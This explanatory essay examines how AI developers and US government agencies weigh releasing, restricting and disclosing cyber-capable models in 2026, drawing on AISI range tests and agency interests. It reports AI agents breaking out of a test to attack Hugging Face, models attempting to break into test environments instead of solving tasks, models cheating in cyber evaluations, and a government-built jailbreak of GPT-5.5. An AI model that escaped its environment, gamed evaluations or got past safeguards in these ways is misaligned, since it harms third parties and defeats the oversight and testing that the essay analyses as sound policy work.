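# Why AI developers and governments differ over cyber-capable models, and how their interests might be reconciled

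## What cyber-capable models are and who decides about them

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find flaws in software, build working attacks on those flaws or break into computer networks with little human help. The strongest ones in late 2026 are general-purpose products. OpenAI sells its newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, for financial modelling, slides and scientific work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and the same model is also skilled at breaking into networks. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train frontier AI models and make their money by selling access to them. Governments regulate these models, buy them and use them to protect their own networks. A choice to release a model, hold it back or describe its abilities therefore affects the two sides differently. In 2026 they clashed over such choices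 several times, mostly in the United States, but they sometimes worked together.

### How a flaw becomes an attack

Suppose a program for viewing pictures has room for a caption of 100 characters, but the programmer forgot to make it reject longer ones. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The flaw does no harm until someone uses an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. Here the exploit could be a picture with a caption so long that the surplus spills into the computer's memory and runs as a command. Finding flaws and building exploits are different skills, and testers can measure them separately. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark that American and British government testers used on the Chinese model Kimi K3, in which the model starts from a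 known vulnerability and has to build the complete exploit.

The flaw is a zero-day until the maker of the picture viewer learns of it and fixes it. The fix, a new version that rejects long captions, is a patch, and it protects only the machines where it is installed. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that patches are usually installed weeks to months after their release, while an AI model may need only minutes or hours to exploit a flaw after discovering it. The same article reports that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities. Building an exploit took expert time, and most flaws were presumably not worth it. If a model can do the work with little expert time, many more flaws become worth attacking.

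Defenders can run the same model on the picture viewer and find the missing check before attackers do. This is why nobody in the dispute proposes doing without such models, and much of the disagreement is about who gets them and in what order.

Developers also use safeguards to limit what users can do with a model. The model refuses some requests, classifiers (smaller programs that screen what goes in and out) block others, and staff monitor accounts for misuse. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to answer anyway. The Decoder reported that British government testers developed one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the testers from checking how well the final version worked.

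### What the tests have measured

Most of the public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, often before their release. A capture-the-flag exercise tests a particular skill in isolation: the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is harder because the model has to chain dozens of steps across many machines in a simulated company network.

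Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts it also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to finish. Any rule based on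 release dates has to account for the fact that a model's abilities can rise considerably between announcements.

These ranges were easy targets in some respects, because nobody was defending them, an attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI supplied the initial network access. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access.

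AISI also tracks the pace of change by estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. It is hard to say how far above, because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

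AISI therefore built a harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research, automated protection on its machines, and no planted route to a successful attack. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review the design. The model starts on a machine with a network connection and no login. It must obtain the hash, a scrambled form, of the administrator's password for the research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do this.

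On 1 December 2026 AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved the simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed (an infrastructure fault cut off the twelfth) and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The five hours reported in headlines was the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI released the two models less than eleven weeks apart, so the median cost of a successful attack on this network fell by about 60% in that time.

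AISI lists many caveats. It tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. No human team was watching the network. One of Windows' stronger protections for stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start. That mistake made the range easier than its description suggests, but it can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same test conditions. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within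 hours, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. That would be difficult for organisations, which usually take weeks to months.

A second set of tests, run by the testing company Irregular, supports the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 attack challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so it is less independent than a government test. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber, the level at which a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

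It is less certain how far test results apply outside the tests. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to read any single score with care. However, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may come from victims learning to recognise such attacks, but I doubt that explains all of it, and the NCSC's warnings suggest that it agrees.

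Time also matters because other developers catch up. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on its cyber tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and its developer can't withdraw them.

### The four decisions

The first decision is what to train. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

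The next decision is who receives the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and that OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default.

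Developers must also decide when to release a model widely, and test scores alone do not determine their choice. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones test in 3 of 10 attempts, the same rate as the first version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose a middle course, a phased rollout that began on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

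The last decision is what information to disclose, and to whom. The first kind of information is the model's abilities. On 7 August, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The second is the flaws that the model finds. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones. The usual practice, coordinated disclosure, is to tell the software's maker privately and publish after a set time. The third is accidents with the developers' own models. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, companies often disclosed these weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

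### Who decides

In the United States, the developer initially makes all four decisions. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*), but participation is voluntary. The government can also restrict access to models. Less than two weeks after the order, the administration barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it could not screen users by nationality (Ferren, *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*).

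"The government" is in practice a number of bodies with different jobs:

- The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology.
- CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, evaluates them before and after release; it had taken the name CAISSI by October 2026.
- The Pentagon buys and uses AI models, and its technology lead, Emil Michael, is vice chair of the president's AI task force.
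- The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Pentagon, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to defend themselves.
- The Treasury works with banks and other financial firms on their cyber security.
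- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates it across agencies.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, advises on science and technology, AI included.

The term "super intelligence" also appears in official documents from late 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", with the same legal meaning for now. On the same day, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the December meeting that produced the first deadlines under the accord.

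### Main events, April to December 2026

| Date | Event | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos launch | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing partners | Just Security |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Trump sets up a voluntary federal review of frontier models | Cameron |
| 12 or 13 June | June directive | The administration bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ferren |
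| 26 June | Sol restriction | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers | AsiaOne |
| July | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's agents break out of a test and attack the AI platform Hugging Face | CNA |
| 3 September | Astra release | OpenAI begins the phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra | Ruberry |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies sign voluntary commitments on controls and audits | Arnold & Porter |
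| 17 November | GPT-6.2 release | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Bloomberg |
| 1 December | Zero Energy result | UK AISI reports that two Astra models solved its hardest range | AISI |
| 3 December | Accord timetable | The White House and the signatories set dates for auditors and board reviews | CNA |

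## What developers gain and lose from release, restriction and disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI earn money when customers use their models, so each week that a finished model stays off general sale costs them revenue. Avoiding this loss, called the delay cost, is a developer's most obvious interest, and it favours release. The other interests are harder to classify, and several can count for or against release depending on what rivals and the government do.

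### Revenue, computing capacity and copying

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it lost by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thought a release would probably have raised Anthropic's annualised revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this estimate and disputes his reasoning. The figure is a guess, but competition increases the loss, because a business that can't buy Mythos Preview can buy GPT-5.5 instead and may not come back.

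A developer also collects less data from a restricted model. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that real-world use is the best material for improving a model, and that this is a major reason developers subsidise subscriptions. He cites an estimate that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of use from Anthropic, or $14,000 from OpenAI's coding product. If he is right, a developer that limits a model to 50 partners gives up training material as well as fees.

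A developer that is short of computing capacity loses less by restricting a model, because it could not have served all the excluded customers anyway. Shortages can arise because developers need specialised chips to answer customers' requests and have to order them long before they know the demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that he was buying capacity cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company, Fortune (2026) reported. Safeguards also use capacity. OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored.

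Fear of copying also gives developers a reason to restrict release. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and a wider release gives it more answers to collect. Just Security reports that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by this method. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a restriction is meant to stop rivals or hackers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June, it secretly made the model worse at helping people build competing language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were angry, and two days later the company apologised and made the limits visible, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

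### Courts, customers, staff and government

A developer that expects victims of a cyberattack to sue it has a reason to restrict its model. The likelihood of such suits is unsettled. In April, Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at odds in Illinois over liability for catastrophes caused by AI. The effect on disclosure is less clear, because a public warning could help a developer show that it took care but could also help a plaintiff show that the developer knew of the danger.

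Customers want a supplier they can trust, and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* describes how a reputation for caution has helped Anthropic win large businesses. They also want the product to work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model, stops. Some customers will be unhappy with the safeguards if they lose a night's work this way.

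Developers need to attract and keep staff because few people can build these models. Thompson thinks Anthropic attracts researchers by letting them work on a powerful technology while being the people who take its dangers seriously, and that OpenAI has lost a great deal of talent to Anthropic. A careless release would put Anthropic's appeal to researchers at risk.

Relations with government are less predictable. In March 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The announcement of Mythos Preview made the administration reconsider, according to Just Security, and several agencies began testing the model despite the ban. Disclosing a dangerous ability had made Anthropic more useful to the government, but it also made the government readier to intervene. Two months later, Amazon told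 White House officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and the administration barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. As Thompson notes, it is awkward for a company to warn that its model is dangerous and then fight a government that acts on the warning.

The safety mission that both companies profess gives them reasons to proceed as well as reasons for caution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. OpenAI says its mission includes making the benefits of AI broadly available. Both arguments may be correct, but they favor the same course as the companies' commercial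 interests, so it is difficult for an outsider to tell how much the mission influences their decisions.

### Costs and benefits that fall on others

Suppose a developer releases a model a month early, and criminals get past its safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer keeps the month's revenue, while the hospital pays for repairs and its patients wait for treatment. The developer bears only the losses that a court, the government or an angry public imposes on it. Economists call harm of this kind, which falls on people who had no part in the sale, a negative externality.

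There is a similar problem with defence. If a model finds a flaw in a popular browser and the browser's maker fixes it, everyone who uses the browser is safer, but almost none of them pay the model's developer. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, writing in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), accept that developers have some reason to pay for defence, since it improves their image and they rely on much of the same software. But these incentives are limited, because developers earn little from much of the remaining work, such as checking that patches function and installing them on fragile, understaffed systems that have to run continuously.

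A developer that follows its own interests will tend to release too early and spend too little on defence. But delay also harms other people. A hospital that would have used the model to find flaws in its own systems loses more than the fee it would have paid, and the developer counts only the fee. In principle, a developer that is short of chips or afraid of copying could therefore restrict a model for too long. Releasing too early seems the more likely mistake for cyber-capable models, because one successful attack can cost far more than the attacker paid to use the model, but this depends on how well the safeguards work.

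Competition weakens a developer's incentive to withhold a model. If a competitor will sell a similar model next month, a developer that withholds its own bears the full cost of the delay but prevents perhaps a month of harm.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Developers have written rules for themselves that are meant to hold even when they conflict with commercial interests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because such a model could do serious damage from inside the company without any malicious user.

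For cyber security, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. When it announced in August that Astra might be Critical, it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

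OpenAI made the firm designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two zero-days it discovered during the test. Experts also tried Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and in the operating system it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

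This is strong evidence of skill, but it covers fewer targets than the "many" systems in the first condition. OpenAI had to make a judgement, and it chose the more burdensome answer.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra was safe enough to release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve therefore got past the model's own refusals, leaving the classifiers and account monitoring to catch it. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through its Daybreak programme.

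The framework changed what OpenAI did in August. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. A group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. On the same day, perhaps by coincidence, Anthropic first gave its staff general access to an early version of Mythos Preview.

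Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence for persuading others to act. It also said that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that no company could alone meet the highest security standard, which is meant to keep out the most capable state hackers. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

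The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that an escape clause already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. They also note that a company has a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so triggers expensive safeguards or a pause. OpenAI faced the same incentive with Astra and made the declaration anyway. Williams and Freund eventually decided that candour about what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it would not keep, though they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also welcomes the honesty in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but he is harsher, saying the company has basically given up on hard barriers to release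 and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, still contains two promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and the other if all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe. Both cover only models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but version 3.0 removed them without explanation.

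Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, although the company's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. OpenAI did have a threshold, found that Astra had crossed it, and released Astra within days. Anyone predicting releases from the companies' written rules would have been wrong in both cases. Governments also cannot count on Anthropic to repeat its decision, because its policy does not require it to.

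### How the developers' reasoning differs

In April, Anthropic said it planned to give defenders a head start and to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would err on the side of broader release, and suggested that some people in the industry used safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands. The two companies now differ little in practice. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities in September.

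Google has a similar framework, with capability levels, some of them for cyberattacks, that call for stronger protections. But Google also makes Chrome and Android, so when a model finds flaws in those products, Google gets much of the benefit itself. The externality is therefore smaller for Google, at least for defence. As a founding partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Google also gained access to a competitor's restricted model to secure its own software.

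Open-weight developers have different gains and losses to weigh. In a 2024 open letter, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. He also argued that open models would be safer because many people could examine them. The Stimson Center similarly argues that a wide community may spot problems that one company misses, and that poorer countries can adapt open models cheaply. It adds that restriction brings only a short delay, because open models soon catch up.

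The safety argument is less convincing for cyber-capable models than for ordinary software. A programmer can spot a missing check by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters and see which attacks it can carry out. The developer also can't recall a released model or monitor its users, so a mistake is permanent. Even the Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

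### The marketing objection

Many people think calling a model too dangerous to release is a way of selling it. Altman compared Anthropic's campaign to telling people you have built a bomb and offering them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warnings. Two months later, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he complained that the company had added some guardrails and begun selling the supposedly dangerous model to anyone who could pay.

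A related theory is that Anthropic did not have enough chips. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors this. OpenAI is a competitor and had an interest in saying so, but the idea is plausible. The online post *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions* puts the price of Mythos at five times that of Opus 4, and estimates that the hardware best suited to it would stay scarce until late 2026. Amodei's caution about buying capacity is also consistent with a shortage.

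Tests by AISI, which had no commercial interest in the model, contradict the claim that the danger was invented. It is more reasonable to claim that Anthropic exaggerated it. Security experts interviewed by Scientific American, in *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, took the abilities seriously, but some doubted the most alarming statements. GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, soon matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's range. Altman's version of the objection is weaker now, because by September his own company was announcing a Critical model and limiting who could use its cyber abilities.

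A shortage of chips explains at most part of Anthropic's behaviour. A company with too little of a product normally sells it to whoever pays the most. Anthropic instead limited partners to cyber security work and set aside $100 million in usage credits for them, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It then released Fable 5 in June, when the hardware was supposedly still scarce. Amazon reported a jailbreak three days after the release, which suggests the worry about safeguards was genuine, even if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed.

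Anthropic could have been worried about attacks, short of chips and pleased with the publicity all at once. If it was short of chips, it gave up less revenue by holding back Mythos Preview than the sales figures would suggest. In that case, the decision is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model if it had plenty of capacity to sell it.

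## What governments gain and lose from the same choices

Suppose an AI model finds a zero-day in a brand of router that American hospitals and a foreign army both use. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, would want the manufacturer to fix it as soon as possible. The NSA might want to read the army's traffic first. The Commerce Department would like the American developer to sell the model abroad, and the president would like to avoid headlines about a hospital shutdown. All four are part of one government, but they could easily disagree about when the developer should release the model, who should get it and what to do about the flaw.

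The aims in the table come from the agencies' duties and public statements. The right-hand column is mostly inference, because officials rarely say publicly how they want developers to release models.

| Body | Aim | What the aim favours |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, intelligence side | Get into foreign networks and read foreign communications | Exclusive government use, and secrecy about flaws |
| NSA, defensive side | Protect military and classified networks | Early access for the NSA, restricted access for others, fast patching |
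| CISA | Protect civilian agencies and critical infrastructure | Restricted access that includes defenders, and prompt disclosure to software makers |
| Military | Fight and defend in cyberspace | Early government use, with few limits and several suppliers |
| Commerce Department | Help American companies sell, and keep sensitive technology from rivals | Early release to most customers, restricted access for rivals |
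| Treasury | Keep banks and payments working | Restricted access that includes banks |
| Elected leaders | Economic growth | Early release |
| Elected leaders | A lead over China | Early release to win customers, restricted access to prevent copying |
| Elected leaders | No blame for a disaster | Restricted access once someone has raised an alarm |

### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA's defensive and intelligence work both depend on finding security flaws, but they call for opposite actions afterwards. If the agency finds a flaw in a router, its defenders want the manufacturer to issue a patch. Its intelligence staff can use the flaw only on unpatched routers, so they gain if the manufacturer never learns of it.

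A model that finds zero-days is therefore worth more to an intelligence agency while its targets and their software suppliers don't have it. If the model can find 100 flaws in the router and only the NSA has it, all 100 stay open until somebody finds them another way. If the manufacturer gets the model and fixes 80, 20 remain. Even a restricted programme such as Project Glasswing reduces the agency's advantage, because Google and Microsoft are partners and foreign governments use their software. The loss is gradual because most organisations take weeks or months to install a patch.

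Secrecy also leaves the American hospitals exposed, and the danger grows as other models catch up. Leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a criminal group might find the same flaw within the year. The government decides whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for its own use through an interagency procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

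The evidence that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos for offence comes from unnamed sources. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to help it use and customise the model. One person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the NSA was using the model in live operations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* is more definite about offensive use but relies on the same report and adds no independent evidence.

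A later account is more modest. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a New York Times report, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

Neither account describes the NSA asking a developer to keep a model from others or leave a flaw unpatched. It is reasonable to infer from the agency's intelligence mission that it would want either, but its defensive staff would have grounds to object. In October the NSA (2026) joined CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), in publishing advice on preparing for and managing AI-related incidents.

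### The NSA's request for all models

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference panel in Maryland on 27 August 2026, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One, access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

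The request makes sense on defensive grounds alone, because an agency that protects networks needs to know what each model could do to them, including models it would never choose for its own work. For offence, having a model before others do matters more. Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government a qualifying model up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. During that time, the NSA could have a model that the router's manufacturer lacks. Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the scheme was fully working, and it is unclear whether agencies may use a model for operations while reviewing it.

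The order also has the NSA's director decide which models count as covered frontier models, in consultation with CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and others. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are to develop the classified benchmark for that decision, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers. A company can't opt out of the assessment, though it can decline to hand over its model, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark.

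There are good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them, and the tasks might also reveal how the NSA breaks into networks. But under this arrangement, an agency with an interest in getting models early also decides which models qualify for early access. The other agencies may restrain it, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

### Civilian defence and the military

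CISA probably gains the most from a pre-release window, the period when chosen defenders have a model and the public does not. If a model finds thousands of flaws at once, power companies and hospitals will need help deciding which to fix first. CISA also loses the most from secrecy, because it can't warn anyone about a flaw it hasn't heard of. But it is in a poor position to press its case. In *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), Senator Warner's office says CISA has lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025 and calls the proposed budget cuts drastic. Warner is a Democratic critic of the administration, but cuts on this scale would weaken any agency, and these came as CISA's workload was growing.

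The military is moving in the other direction. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. He set up a task force across the two to work out how to run models from OpenAI, Google and others safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays Politico's reporting. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, said AI tools were becoming essential for both offense and defense. The Pentagon has also signed agreements with seven companies to use their models on classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. A later count was eight.

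Defence and intelligence agencies need a continuing supply of models but not a public release, although the military benefits indirectly when commercial sales pay for better models. A June directive told the agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and to buy from a range of suppliers. One reason is that a supplier may object to military uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Another is that one part of the government may cut off another's access, as when parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 because of the administration's export restrictions.

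More organisations may also come to benefit from unpatched flaws. In August a presidential memorandum ordered a programme in which approved private companies would carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not rule out AI agents, and infers that the administration is probably open to using them. If so, the contractors would also benefit from keeping flaws secret.

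The same article warns that agents could hit the wrong target, interfere with other American operations or provoke a military response. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July even though nobody told them to attack a real company. Agents ordered to attack real targets could do more damage if they got out of control, so the military also takes a risk by using a model too early.

### Trade, finance and elected leaders

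The Commerce Department has conflicting aims. It promotes American business, which favours selling models widely, but it also controls exports, which can mean keeping models from foreigners. Its testing centre wants access to models before release, preferably to versions with weaker safeguards. Reuters reports that developers frequently provide such versions. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, the testing agreements also lead companies to improve their products voluntarily. Commerce can therefore want both early government access to a model and a quick public release.

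The Treasury worries about banks, because those without early access to a cyber-capable model can't use it to find flaws in their own payment systems before someone else does. On 4 June Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to strengthen the financial system's defences as Anthropic prepared to release models of the Mythos class, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026). Bessent told Senator Mark Warner that the administration's executive order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", FedScoop reported. Finance ministries care about innovation too, because they want the growth and tax revenue that AI may bring.

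Competition with China gives elected leaders reasons both to release models and to restrict them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that he wanted American open-source AI to be the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This would help American companies compete with Chinese ones for users. On the same day, the White House told developers that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models. The government therefore planned to promote models that nobody can withdraw, while excluding them from the programme meant to find dangerous ones. Wide adoption would also reduce the NSA's advantage, since foreign targets could use a capable American open model to find and fix their own security flaws.

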